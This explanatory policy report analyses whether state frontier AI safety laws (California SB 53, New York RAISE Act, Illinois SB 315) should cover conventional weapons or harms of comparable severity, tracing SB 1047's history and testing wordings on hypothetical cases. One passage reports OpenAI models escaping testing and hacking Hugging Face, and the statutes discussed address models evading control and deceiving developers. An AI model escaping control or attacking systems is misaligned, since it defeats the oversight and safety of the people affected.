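# Should state frontier AI laws cover conventional weapons or other harms of comparable severity?

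## What the three state laws cover now, and the two proposed changes

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most powerful AI models, known as frontier models. Each law requires the companies that build these models to describe how they assess whether a model could contribute to mass death or enormous property damage, and to disclose the results. All three legislatures called this danger "catastrophic risk" and defined it by a closed list of things a model might do. The only weapons on the list are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. One proposed change would add conventional weapons, meaning all non-CBRN weapons, from explosives and firearms to missiles and armed drones. The other would add any other harm of comparable severity, however it is caused.

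Suppose a frontier model gives a man expert-level help in planning to bomb a crowded stadium, and the bomb kills 200 people. None of the three laws counts the risk of such an attack as a catastrophic risk, because the bomb is not a CBRN weapon, a human directed the model throughout, and the model never escaped anyone's control. If the model had helped him build a bomb that scatters radioactive material, the attack would fall within the list.

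California's SB 53 was the first of the three laws. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, having vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before (the law firm Goodwin, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk*, 2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, also dates from 2025, but in 2026 the legislature replaced its text with a version closer to California's (the law firm Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

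### The definition, part by part

The three definitions match almost word for word. California's appears in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation. New York's is in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), and Illinois's is in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Summaries can differ from these texts, so they are worth checking. Levi and colleagues give New York's threshold as 100 people, but the current section says 50. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) includes fraud among the listed crimes, but the Illinois text lists "theft by false pretense" instead.

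A catastrophic risk must be "a foreseeable and material risk", so a developer may have to report on a danger that has not yet hurt anyone. None of the laws defines "foreseeable" or "material", though lawyers know both words from fields such as negligence and securities disclosure. The risk must arise from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, which includes a model that a company has trained and keeps for its own staff.

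The developer's activity must also "materially contribute" to the harm. It can do so without being the sole cause, and even if a human chose to commit the attack, but a trivial contribution is not enough. People who test models for dangerous abilities use a related idea, uplift, which is how much more harm a person could cause with a model than without it. The statutes do not use that word, but a model that gives a bomber no uplift has probably not contributed materially to the bombing.

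The harm must also involve more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage and losses. The dead and the seriously injured appear to count together. Property can be tangible or intangible, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count. The harm must all come from a single incident. If a model helped 60 people commit 60 separate murders, the definition would not apply on its plain wording, even though the total is above 50. That limit probably matters more for firearms, where one attack usually harms fewer people, than for a pathogen that spreads from a single release.

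Finally, the incident has to involve a frontier model doing at least one of these things:

- providing "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon;
- engaging, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", in a cyberattack, or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it;
- evading the control of its developer or its user.

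Only the CBRN item covers a model that helps a human do harm. The item on unsupervised conduct covers a model that acts by itself, and the item on evading control covers one that has escaped human control. The stadium bombing therefore falls outside the definition. A cyberattack seems to fall outside it too if a hacker directs the model through every stage, because the hacker is supervising the model.

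The definition may therefore already cover some uses of conventional weapons that are autonomous, meaning that once activated they select and attack targets without further human action. For example, if a model flew an armed drone into a crowd with no human supervising, its conduct could be murder by the statutory test, regardless of the type of weapon. How many such uses the definition covers depends on what counts as "meaningful" human oversight, which the statutes also leave open.

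A court probably could not read "chemical weapon" to include a bomb, even though explosives are chemicals. None of the laws defines the phrase, but it ordinarily means a weapon that injures by poisoning. Under SB 53, courts must construe the act liberally to serve its purposes, but the legislature's opening findings identify the dangers it had in mind as AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Those dangers roughly match the three items and give no basis for including explosives.

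Each law also excludes three kinds of risk from the definition. One exclusion covers information from a model that the public can already get "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on broad data; frontier models are the largest of them.) This exclusion would matter a lot if legislators added conventional weapons, because so much about explosives and firearms is already in print. But it applies to information, and it would be harder to argue that other kinds of help, such as adapting a plan to a specific building, are available elsewhere in similar form.

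Another exclusion covers "lawful activity of the federal government", so the armed forces' own lawful use of a model in a weapon would stay outside the definition even if the list named autonomous weapons. No matching exclusion covers foreign governments or private buyers. California adds a clause under which SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer.

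The remaining exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to it. This adds little, because the main definition already requires a material contribution. It may be meant to reassure developers whose models run inside other companies' products.

### Which companies the laws cover

A frontier model is a foundation model whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change the developer makes. A company that has trained or begun to train such a model is a "frontier developer". It becomes a "large frontier developer", with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

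Neither threshold depends on weapons, so adding autonomous weapons to the list would not bring any new companies under these laws. A firm that builds a small, specialised program to pick out targets for a drone would stay outside the laws however dangerous its product, because it is not training a general-purpose model and uses far fewer than 10^26 operations. An amendment would reach only general-purpose models, such as those behind the main commercial chatbots and coding agents, and the help they might give to people who make or use weapons.

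New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts accredited New York universities doing academic research. SB 53 has no such express geographic limit, and Morrison Foerster thinks it may apply outside California. These geographic limits may matter little in practice because developers sell nationwide. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three laws as a de facto national standard.

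### The duties that depend on the definition

The main duty is for large developers to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The framework describes the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it applies when a model does, its use of outside assessors, and the risks from its internal use of the model. If conventional weapons were on the list of catastrophic risks, the company would have to explain how it judges whether a model is dangerously good at helping with them.

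Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or a substantially modified one. Much of the report is unrelated to catastrophic risk, such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They can put all this in the "system card", the technical document commonly published with a new model. They must also send a state office confidential summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, so a public report on weapons risk could contain little detail.

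The laws require developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two depend on the definition of catastrophic risk: harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The other two are theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its behaviour) and loss of control of a model, and both count only if someone dies or is injured. None of the four applies in the stadium case, so a developer that found the bomber's conversations in its logs would not have to file an incident report under any of these laws.

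A ban on false statements has the same limit. Frontier developers may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that falsely told the public that its model could not help anyone build a bomb would not breach that ban today, though other laws on deceptive statements might apply.

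California and Illinois also protect certain employees who report a danger to public safety "resulting from a catastrophic risk". California's protection is in a separate code, which repeats the main definition of catastrophic risk but refers to foundation models instead of frontier models. Amending only one definition would either protect employees who report dangers that the company need not assess, or require the company to assess dangers that employees are not protected for reporting.

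Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with its framework and disclosure duties, and reviews its internal controls. The auditor does not have to decide whether the model is safe. If the law's list of risks were longer, the audit would also have to cover the company's work on the added risks.

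| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
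| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

In each state, the attorney general sues for the penalties in the table. Only large developers are liable for them, though frontier developers with lower revenues have some of the same duties. New York is already preparing to enforce its law. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI unit on November 17, 2026.

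### Disclosure without a ban

Nothing in these duties forbids a company to release a dangerous model. New York and Illinois do bar large developers from operating without a current disclosure statement on file, but that statement, set out for New York in the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), is about owners, addresses and contacts. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls the California bill's approach "very light-touch" and notes that it sets no particular standards for the disclosures. A wider definition would therefore expand what companies must assess and report, but it would not make it unlawful to offer a model that can help with a bomb or to sell a model to an arms maker.

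Critics see this as the law's main weakness. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that SB 53 does not require a company to mitigate a substantial catastrophic risk it finds in a model already on the market. ARI also argues that the law does not stop a developer from publishing a framework that amounts to doing nothing, and that the state has no systematic way to check compliance. It quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

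The objection is right about the text, except that a large developer must comply with its own framework and can be fined for breaking it. A company that promises to withhold a model above a certain level of danger is therefore bound by that promise until it changes its framework, which it can do by publishing the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York and Illinois have the same arrangement, although Illinois's audits partly address the complaint about checking.

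In August 2026 OpenAI, one of the regulated companies, asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. The request came after OpenAI's models escaped from testing and hacked the AI company Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

These duties are light, which limits both the benefit and the burden of adding conventional weapons to the list. A developer could assess the risk, report it and carry on. The added burden would be mostly testing and paperwork, plus the legal exposure that comes with any public statement.

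### Two ways to widen the list

The naming amendment would add conventional weapons, autonomous weapons or both to the list. The catch-all amendment would add a category for any other harm as severe as those listed, like the one in the vetoed SB 1047.

Either change would need a new act in each state, and California's annual review is unlikely to prompt one. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only for "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", not "catastrophic risk". The offices in New York and Illinois may recommend any update to the law in their yearly reports, but the first reports are not due until January 2028 in New York and January 2029 in Illinois. New York's office can also make rules and consider additional reporting requirements to carry out the act, but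 that power does not obviously extend to changing a definition set in the statute.

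## The legislative record: how the open-ended clause appeared and disappeared

California's legislature passed a catch-all clause in 2024 as part of SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener had introduced that February. The bill listed three specific dangers and added a category for any others as severe. Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. Wiener's SB 53 of 2025 left the category out, and the New York and Illinois laws do not have it either. No public explanation for the change is known. None of these bills named conventional weapons.

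### The clause in SB 1047

The final text of the bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), used the term "critical harm" where the current laws use "catastrophic risk". A critical harm was one that a very large AI model caused or "materially enabled". The list began with three specific kinds:

- the creation or use of a CBRN weapon "in a manner that results in mass casualties";
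- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carried out the attacks or gave "precise instructions" for them;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model's own conduct under "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision", if the same conduct by a human would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or would amount to soliciting or abetting one.

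The last item covered "Other grave harms to public safety and security that are of comparable severity", measured against the three above it.

This item did not limit how the harm came about, so it might have covered a bombing. The bill gave a figure for damage but did not define "mass casualties", so it was unclear how many deaths a new kind of harm had to cause to qualify. The bill's exclusions also applied to this item. One of them, like an exclusion in the current laws, was for information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

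The bill's wording was different when it was introduced on February 7. That version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), listed harms that a model with a "hazardous capability" could enable. The harm had to be "significantly more difficult to cause" without such a model, which amounts to an uplift test. The last item began "Other threats" instead of "Other grave harms". The phrase "other comparably severe threats", which appears in some accounts of the bill, is a paraphrase from a committee analysis, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

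By April 16 the California Legislature had amended the bill three times without changing the clause. The word "grave" was added between then and June 18, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection heard the bill. The committee's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), proposed changing "threats" to "harms" as part of a wider rewrite that dropped "hazardous capability" and put everything in terms of "critical harm". The analysis described this rewrite as a simplification. A grave harm is arguably narrower than a threat, but the analysis does not suggest that anyone wanted to narrow the clause.

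Changes to the other items probably mattered more. The clause covered harms comparable to the three specific ones, so any change to those also changed what counted as comparable. In February, the items on cyberattacks and on a model's own conduct counted only financial damage. From June they also counted mass casualties, which made it easier to argue that the clause covered an attack that killed many people but destroyed little property.

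| | Introduced, February 7 | Committee's proposal, June 18 | Final text, late August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main term | Hazardous capability | Critical harm | Critical harm |
| Open-ended item | "Other threats" of comparable severity | "Other grave harms" of comparable severity | "Other grave harms" of comparable severity |
| Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | $500 million of damage | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | The same, if the model attacks or gives precise instructions |
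| Model's own conduct | $500 million of damage; any violation of the Penal Code | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage; serious or violent felonies | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage; crimes requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence |
| Release despite an unreasonable risk | Developer must "refrain" | Prohibited | Prohibited |

### What developers had to do about it

In the February version, a developer had to decide before training whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. A developer that could do so certified this under penalty of perjury and avoided most of the other duties. The open-ended item made certification hard, because the developer had to rule out dangers the bill did not name as well as the three it did.

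A developer that could not rule out hazardous capabilities in a model needed a written safety protocol, a way to shut the model down, and protections against theft and misuse. It also could not train the model while there was an unreasonable risk that someone, or the model itself, would use those capabilities to cause a critical harm. A similar restriction applied to putting the model into widespread use.

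The April amendments made the early determination optional and renamed it a "limited duty exemption". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then proposed abolishing it, partly because a developer had to make the judgement before the model existed. The committee also thought "refrain" was too weak. It quoted a dictionary definition about not following a passing impulse, and said the bill arguably only required developers to try their best not to release a dangerous model. The committee replaced the word with a plain prohibition.

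The final text still barred a developer from releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could reasonably do so, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It also had to send the attorney general a yearly statement on the critical harms its models might cause, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026.

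If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30 percent for later violations. The bill mostly covered models trained with more than $100 million of computing power, so the maximum penalty for a first violation would usually have been above $10 million.

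All of this applied to the open-ended item just as it did to nerve gas or a nuclear bomb. Under SB 1047, a developer could have broken the law by releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of a harm no legislator had thought of. If California added the same clause to SB 53, the developer would have to assess and disclose such a risk but could still release the model. Someone who thought the clause was unfair in 2024 could therefore accept it now without being inconsistent.

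### What supporters and opponents said about it

People argued about SB 1047 for most of a year, but very little about this clause. Shortly before the veto, Brookings reviewed the main disputes in *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024). It found that opponents had misrepresented four things in particular, none of which concerned the list of harms: how sure of a model's safety a developer had to be, what the penalty of perjury meant, whether the shutdown requirement applied to models that anyone could download, and whether the bill covered small companies.

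Opponents often complained that the bill was vague or too broad, but their complaints were mostly about parts of the bill other than the open-ended clause. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, called the rules on reporting safety incidents vague and objected that developers might be liable for uses of their models that they could not control. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, wrote that developers would have to guard against "every conceivable harm". An open-ended list strengthens that objection, but the group did not mention the clause in the passages that the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted.

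Dean Ball, a policy analyst and early critic, reprinted all four items in *California's Effort to Strangle AI* (2024). He objected that a developer could not know before training that nobody would use its model in, say, an attack on a water plant. That objection would apply equally if the list had ended after the third item. *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024), a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, objected to the whole definition, calling the "hazardous capability" designation unreasonable because it might make developers liable for what other people did with their models.

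At least one critic singled out the clause, arguing in an online discussion of the August text that California officials could stretch "other grave harms" to cover a misleading political image, and that the threat alone might lead companies to censor their models. A defender of the bill replied that the definition was specific and that courts would enforce it as written. The defender's summary of the definition mentioned weapons of mass destruction, mass casualties and $500 million in damage, but left out the clause. The critic's concern about speech is a reason to draft the clause carefully, whether or not one thinks the law should cover conventional weapons.

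Supporters did not say much about the clause either. LawAI, a research institute, paraphrased it in a commentary and approved of concentrating on the most dangerous systems, but did not discuss what else the clause might cover. When the bill passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, described the bill's purpose as protecting people from the three specific items: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; chemical, nuclear and biological weapons; and automated crime.

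The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that supported the bill, asked for a wider definition. In a letter that the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted, it asked the bill's author to remove the $500 million threshold for cyberattacks and autonomous crime, and to count property damage from CBRN weapons as well as casualties. These changes would have covered more incidents involving the dangers already listed, but added no new weapons. The committee's analysts restated the open-ended item in one sentence. They called other language in the bill "arguably overly vague", referring to the outside guidance that developers had to follow, and worried about how often the word "reasonable" appeared. They were clearly looking for unclear drafting, so it is mildly surprising that they did not comment on this clause when they discussed the definition.

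### How close the discussion came to conventional weapons

Conventional weapons did come up a few times in 2024, though never as a proposed addition to the list.

The Senate committee's analysis quoted Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, describing to the US Senate how outside experts had tested GPT-4 before its release. Among other things, they examined information about the spread of "conventional and unconventional weapons". The committee used the quotation to show that companies already tested their models for safety. It did not point out that the testing covered conventional weapons, which the bill left off its list.

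The Assembly committee came closer with the example of a robot that goes on a stabbing spree. The bill at that stage covered only harms that would be much harder to cause without the model. The committee pointed out that the bill might therefore not cover the robot's attack, since its creator could just as easily have used a knife. It considered this a mistake and replaced the test with a narrower exclusion for publicly accessible information. The committee therefore wanted the bill to cover an AI system that kills people with an ordinary weapon. But the robot acted by itself, so it fell under the item on a model's own conduct. The committee did not discuss a model that helps a human attacker.

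Members of the public did raise that case in the comments on *On the Proposed California SB 1047* (2024), a blog post about the February text. One reader asked whether a simple fertilizer bomb would be enough to cause mass casualties, and suggested that an ordinary downloadable model could probably help someone build one. The same reader imagined a user giving a model a credit card and control of robots, then telling it to destroy a building. Another reader thought some of these examples would fail the bill's test that the harm be much harder to cause without the model. That objection is sensible and applies to any amendment, because even with an open-ended list, whether the law covers a fertilizer bomb may depend mainly on how much the model helped.

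The rest of the bill suggests that its drafters had CBRN weapons and cyberattacks in mind. The legislature's findings were the same in February and August, and the only threats they named were weapons of mass destruction and weapons with "cyber-offensive capabilities". The final text also created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with one seat for an expert in CBRN weapons and another for an expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, but none for an expert in explosives, firearms or military systems. However, the findings introduced their examples with the word "including", and the drafters kept the open-ended item, so their focus on certain dangers does not show that they decided to exclude others.

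### The veto and the expert report

Newsom's veto message appears not to mention the clause. Newsom objected mainly that SB 1047 chose which models to regulate by their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone was using them in high-risk settings. He warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Both points concern which models the bill covered, so they would have applied equally to a bill with a closed list of harms.

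After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes to advise on what California should do instead. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, arguing among other things that its shutdown rule would kill open-source AI and that coders would have to predict every possible use of their models. In its final report, in June 2025, the group recommended more transparency from developers, a system for reporting incidents and protection for whistleblowers. It also said that evidence had grown, even since its draft in March, that models could help novices with CBRN weapons.

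The report set out policy principles and contained no legal definition of catastrophic risk. It may well have encouraged the legislature to replace a ban with disclosure duties, and it featured CBRN weapons prominently, but neither fact explains why the new list had to be closed. If anything, an open-ended category is more workable in a law that relies on disclosure than in one that forbids releases.

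### The closed lists that followed

SB 53 began as a narrower bill and gained its main disclosure duties in July 2025. By then its definition of catastrophic risk was a closed list. The July version set the casualty threshold at 100, and the September version, which became law, lowered it to 50.

That change broadened the law, so the legislature's motive was not simply to cut the definition back wherever it could. SB 53 also added a model evading the control of its developer or user, a danger SB 1047 had not listed by name. Other changes narrowed the law. SB 53 doubled the damage threshold from $500 million to $1 billion, changed "limited" human oversight to "no meaningful" oversight, and dropped cyberattacks directed by a human, which SB 1047 had covered if the model gave precise instructions.

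New York closed its list separately. The original RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, used SB 1047's term "critical harm" and much of its wording. It covered only CBRN weapons and conduct by a model that would be a crime if a human committed it. Like SB 1047, it prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. California closed its list in a law with no ban, so the need to define a ban precisely could explain New York's choice but not California's.

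In March 2026 New York replaced "critical harm" with a close copy of California's definition, and Illinois used nearly the same text a few months later. Both states wanted their laws to match California's, which is enough to explain why their lists are the same. It would be a mistake to count the three laws as three separate judgements that conventional weapons do not belong.

The most recent definition, in a federal bill called the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) of July 2026, adds "cyber weapon" to the weapons it names but still leaves out conventional weapons. This is the best evidence so far that drafters reconsidered the list of weapons. It is unclear whether they considered explosives or armed drones and rejected them, or were thinking only about hacking, which had become a much more pressing problem by mid-2026. The addition shows that legislators can name another type of weapon without rewriting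 the whole definition.

### What the silence can and cannot tell us

The legislative record does not show that legislators decided to leave conventional weapons out. A decision like that would normally leave some trace, such as a rejected amendment, a letter asking for the exclusion, or a line in an analysis saying that other laws already deal with bombs and guns, but none has come to light. Most likely, the subject hardly came up. The bills' drafters listed the harms they were worried about, which were engineered diseases, hacking and loss of control.

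Wiener kept the catch-all clause in every version of SB 1047, so its omission from his successor bill was probably deliberate. After the veto, the aim may have been to give companies more certainty or to remove an easy target for opponents. Both explanations are plausible, but they are guesses, and neither would show what legislators thought about conventional weapons in particular.

A wish for a shorter list is a less convincing reason for dropping the open-ended item, because SB 53 also added an item on evading control, which kept the number of dangers about the same. A political compromise over the list's breadth is more plausible, since sponsors and companies often settle such disputes in private, but the public record would look much the same whether or not they had.

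This silence is weak evidence because committee analyses and advocacy letters record only part of what legislators discuss. A member may have raised the point in a hearing or a private meeting. The legislature's votes for SB 1047 were not an endorsement of the clause either, because members were voting on the whole bill and most of the debate was about other parts of it.

A sponsor of the catch-all amendment today can point to wording that both houses of California's legislature have passed, but will probably have to explain why the same senator's next bill left it out. A sponsor of an amendment naming conventional weapons has no recorded rejection to overcome, but also has no earlier text to restore, and so would have to make the case from the beginning, with evidence about what the models can do.

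## What each wording would add, tested on the same cases

The three laws would cover the stadium bombing if they added conventional weapons, and probably also if they added an open-ended category. They would not cover it if they added only autonomous weapons. The wordings differ more in what else they cover, and some could extend to lawful arms manufacturing or even the collapse of a dam.

### Four illustrative texts

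These texts are illustrations, not bills. The restored clause would be a separate sentence in the definition of catastrophic risk, and each of the other texts would be a new item in that definition's list.

1. Conventional weapons named: "Providing expert-level assistance in the creation or use of a conventional weapon, meaning any weapon that is not a chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear weapon."
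2. Only autonomous weapons named: "Providing expert-level assistance in the creation or use of a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a person."
3. SB 1047's clause restored: "Catastrophic risk also includes a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will cause or materially enable other grave harms to public safety and security, of comparable severity to those above."
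4. Catch-all tied to the existing thresholds: "Providing any other assistance, or engaging in any other conduct, that materially contributes to the harm."

The texts that name weapons cover help with "creation or use", whereas the current CBRN item covers "creation or release". "Release" fits a gas or a germ but not a rifle. The word "use" also matters if a bomber already has explosives and wants a model's help only with planning the attack.

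The restored clause needs its own sentence because SB 1047 had a different structure. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), each specific harm had its own measure of scale, and the open-ended clause on harms of comparable severity had no number. In the current laws, a single casualty and damage threshold applies to the whole list. If a legislature added the old clause to that list as a fourth item, the threshold would apply to it too, and the words about comparable severity would add almost nothing.

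For harms outside the list, the clause leaves a developer to judge whether 40 deaths, or a long blackout that kills nobody, is comparable. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, may object to that. When she signed the original RAISE Act, she said it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That version had a closed list of harms, so the same objection would apply even more strongly to an open-ended clause with no numerical threshold.

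The threshold catch-all clearly defines how much harm is required but allows a very broad range of causes. It covers anything a model does that contributes to enough deaths or damage, so the three existing items would become only examples. It would also remove the limits legislators wrote into those items. For instance, it would cover a cyberattack that a hacker directs from start to finish, which the current wording probably does not.

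### The five cases

In each hypothetical case below, more than 50 people die in a single incident that the developer could have foreseen, and the model gives expert-level help that is not publicly available elsewhere.

| Case | Current laws | Conventional weapons named | Autonomous weapons named | SB 1047's clause restored | Catch-all with thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man bombs a stadium with a model's help | No | Yes | No | Probably | Yes |
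| Attackers launch armed drones running software that a model wrote | Probably not | Yes | Probably, if the software picks the targets | Probably | Yes |
| A contractor uses a model to design munitions and sells them lawfully to a foreign army, which uses them in a war | No | Possibly | Possibly, if the munitions are autonomous | Probably not | Possibly |
| A model helps someone invent and use a new kind of weapon that is not CBRN | No | Yes | Only if it is autonomous | Probably | Yes |
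| Engineers follow a model's faulty advice and a dam fails | No | No | No | Unclear | Yes |

The autonomous-weapons text does not cover the bombing, because an ordinary bomb does not select targets. Under the restored clause, the 200 deaths are clearly comparable in severity to the listed harms, but a court would still have to decide whether the clause covers a kind of weapon that the legislature left off the list.

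The drone case falls outside the current laws. The attackers asked for the software and launched the drones, so humans supervised what the model did. The program on the drones is also separate software, not a frontier model, so the killings are probably not the model's own conduct. If the model had flown the drones without supervision, the current item on unsupervised crimes could apply. The laws therefore treat two very similar attacks differently depending on whether the model writes the targeting software or does the targeting.

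This is where the autonomous-weapons text would help most. It would mainly close a real but fairly narrow gap by covering weapons that people build with a model's help and that then choose targets without the model.

In the munitions case, a naming amendment could cover more than its sponsors want. The definition of catastrophic risk covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to mass death, even if the deaths are lawful. An army could lawfully kill more than 50 people in one strike, so a developer that sells a model to arms makers might have to assess and disclose that risk. The exclusion for lawful federal activity might not cover a contractor's design work, and it would not cover a foreign buyer.

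A legislature could fix this with another exclusion for arms makers that hold the required federal licences. A general exclusion for "lawful activity" would be too broad, because an attacker's preparations, such as buying ordinary parts, may be legal until the attack begins. The restored clause has less need of an exclusion for arms makers, since "public safety and security" most naturally means the safety of people at home.

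Whether the law covers the new kind of weapon depends largely on how it defines "conventional weapon". The illustrative text covers it only because it defines the term as any weapon that is not CBRN. If the legislature left the term undefined, a court might take "conventional" to mean an established type of weapon. A list of bombs, guns, missiles and drones would also leave the new weapon out. Even the broadest text covers only foreseeable risks, so a developer would not have to assess a weapon that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

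The dam is the hardest case for the threshold catch-all. Professionals relied on bad advice from a model, with no weapon, crime or loss of control involved. If this counts, so does the use of a model in medicine, aviation or construction wherever one error could kill more than 50 people. Some people would welcome this because deaths from an accident matter as much as deaths from an attack. But it would turn a law about misuse and loss of control into one about product safety, where other regulators already have rules and inspectors.

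The restored clause might cover the dam as well. A failed dam is a grave harm to public safety, but most of SB 1047's specific harms were attacks or crimes, so a court could reasonably decide either way.

Legislators could avoid most of these problems by naming crimes instead of weapons. The current laws list murder and assault, but only where a model acts without meaningful human oversight. A new item could cover expert-level assistance to a person who commits either crime. It would cover the bombing, the drones and the new weapon, but not the dam or the lawful sale, and legislators wouldn't have to define any weapon. It would work least well for killings whose legality is disputed, such as those in a foreign army's air strike, because the developer would have to apply the law of war.

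Another approach is to name what an attack damages. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bob Latta of Ohio offered in June, would let AI companies cooperate on certain risks without breaking antitrust law. Its list of risks names CBRN and offensive cyber weapons but not conventional weapons, and it has no catch-all. It also includes disruption of critical infrastructure that is likely to have a significant effect on public safety, however the AI causes it. An item like this could cover help with a physical attack on a power station, although it might also cover the dam.

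### Where a definition of a weapon could come from

A legislature that names weapons could borrow an existing definition, though the existing ones serve other purposes. To choose among them, it could use criteria from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). Under that bill, when the Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions of covered models and companies, it must consider whether a company could apply a definition early, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders could verify the result. These criteria do not govern the bill's list of harms, but they would suit it just as well.

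**Section 11417 of California's Penal Code**, which the legal research site Counsel Stack reproduces, defines "weapon of mass destruction". The definition covers CBRN agents, the deliberate release of industrial chemicals as a weapon, and aircraft, vessels and certain vehicles "used as a destructive weapon". That last phrase requires an intent to cause widespread death or serious injury through fire, explosion or the release of an agent.

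Under this definition a truck bomb can count, but a suitcase bomb of the same power does not. A truck that someone drives into a crowd does not count either, unless the driver means to cause a fire, an explosion or a release. A law that borrowed the section would cover some bombings and miss others, regardless of how many people they kill. The section's exceptions are more useful. They protect lawful industrial and agricultural uses of chemicals and certain registered research, and a similar one could protect licensed arms makers.

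Federal firearms law uses the term **"destructive device"** for bombs, grenades, mines, larger rockets and missiles, similar devices, and most large-bore guns. The term excludes ordinary rifles and handguns, as well as devices not designed or adapted as weapons. Courts and prosecutors have used it since the 1960s, so a developer's lawyers could apply it with little guesswork.

This wording is probably the best existing definition for the stadium case. It would also keep a frontier AI law out of most arguments about guns, but it would miss the rare shooting that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. It would cover an explosive carried by an armed drone, but not an ordinary gun mounted on one.

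The federal crime of using a weapon of mass destruction covers destructive devices, which is how prosecutors could bring that charge over the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. A grenade can therefore be a weapon of mass destruction under that law, even though few people would call it one.

**The Pentagon's definition of weapons of mass destruction.** For a time, the Pentagon's official dictionary said that weapons of mass destruction could include high explosives, which are found in ordinary mortar rounds, artillery shells and hand grenades. The definition referred to a high order of destruction, but that phrase was vague and there was no minimum number of casualties, so a literal reader could include much of an infantry unit's equipment.

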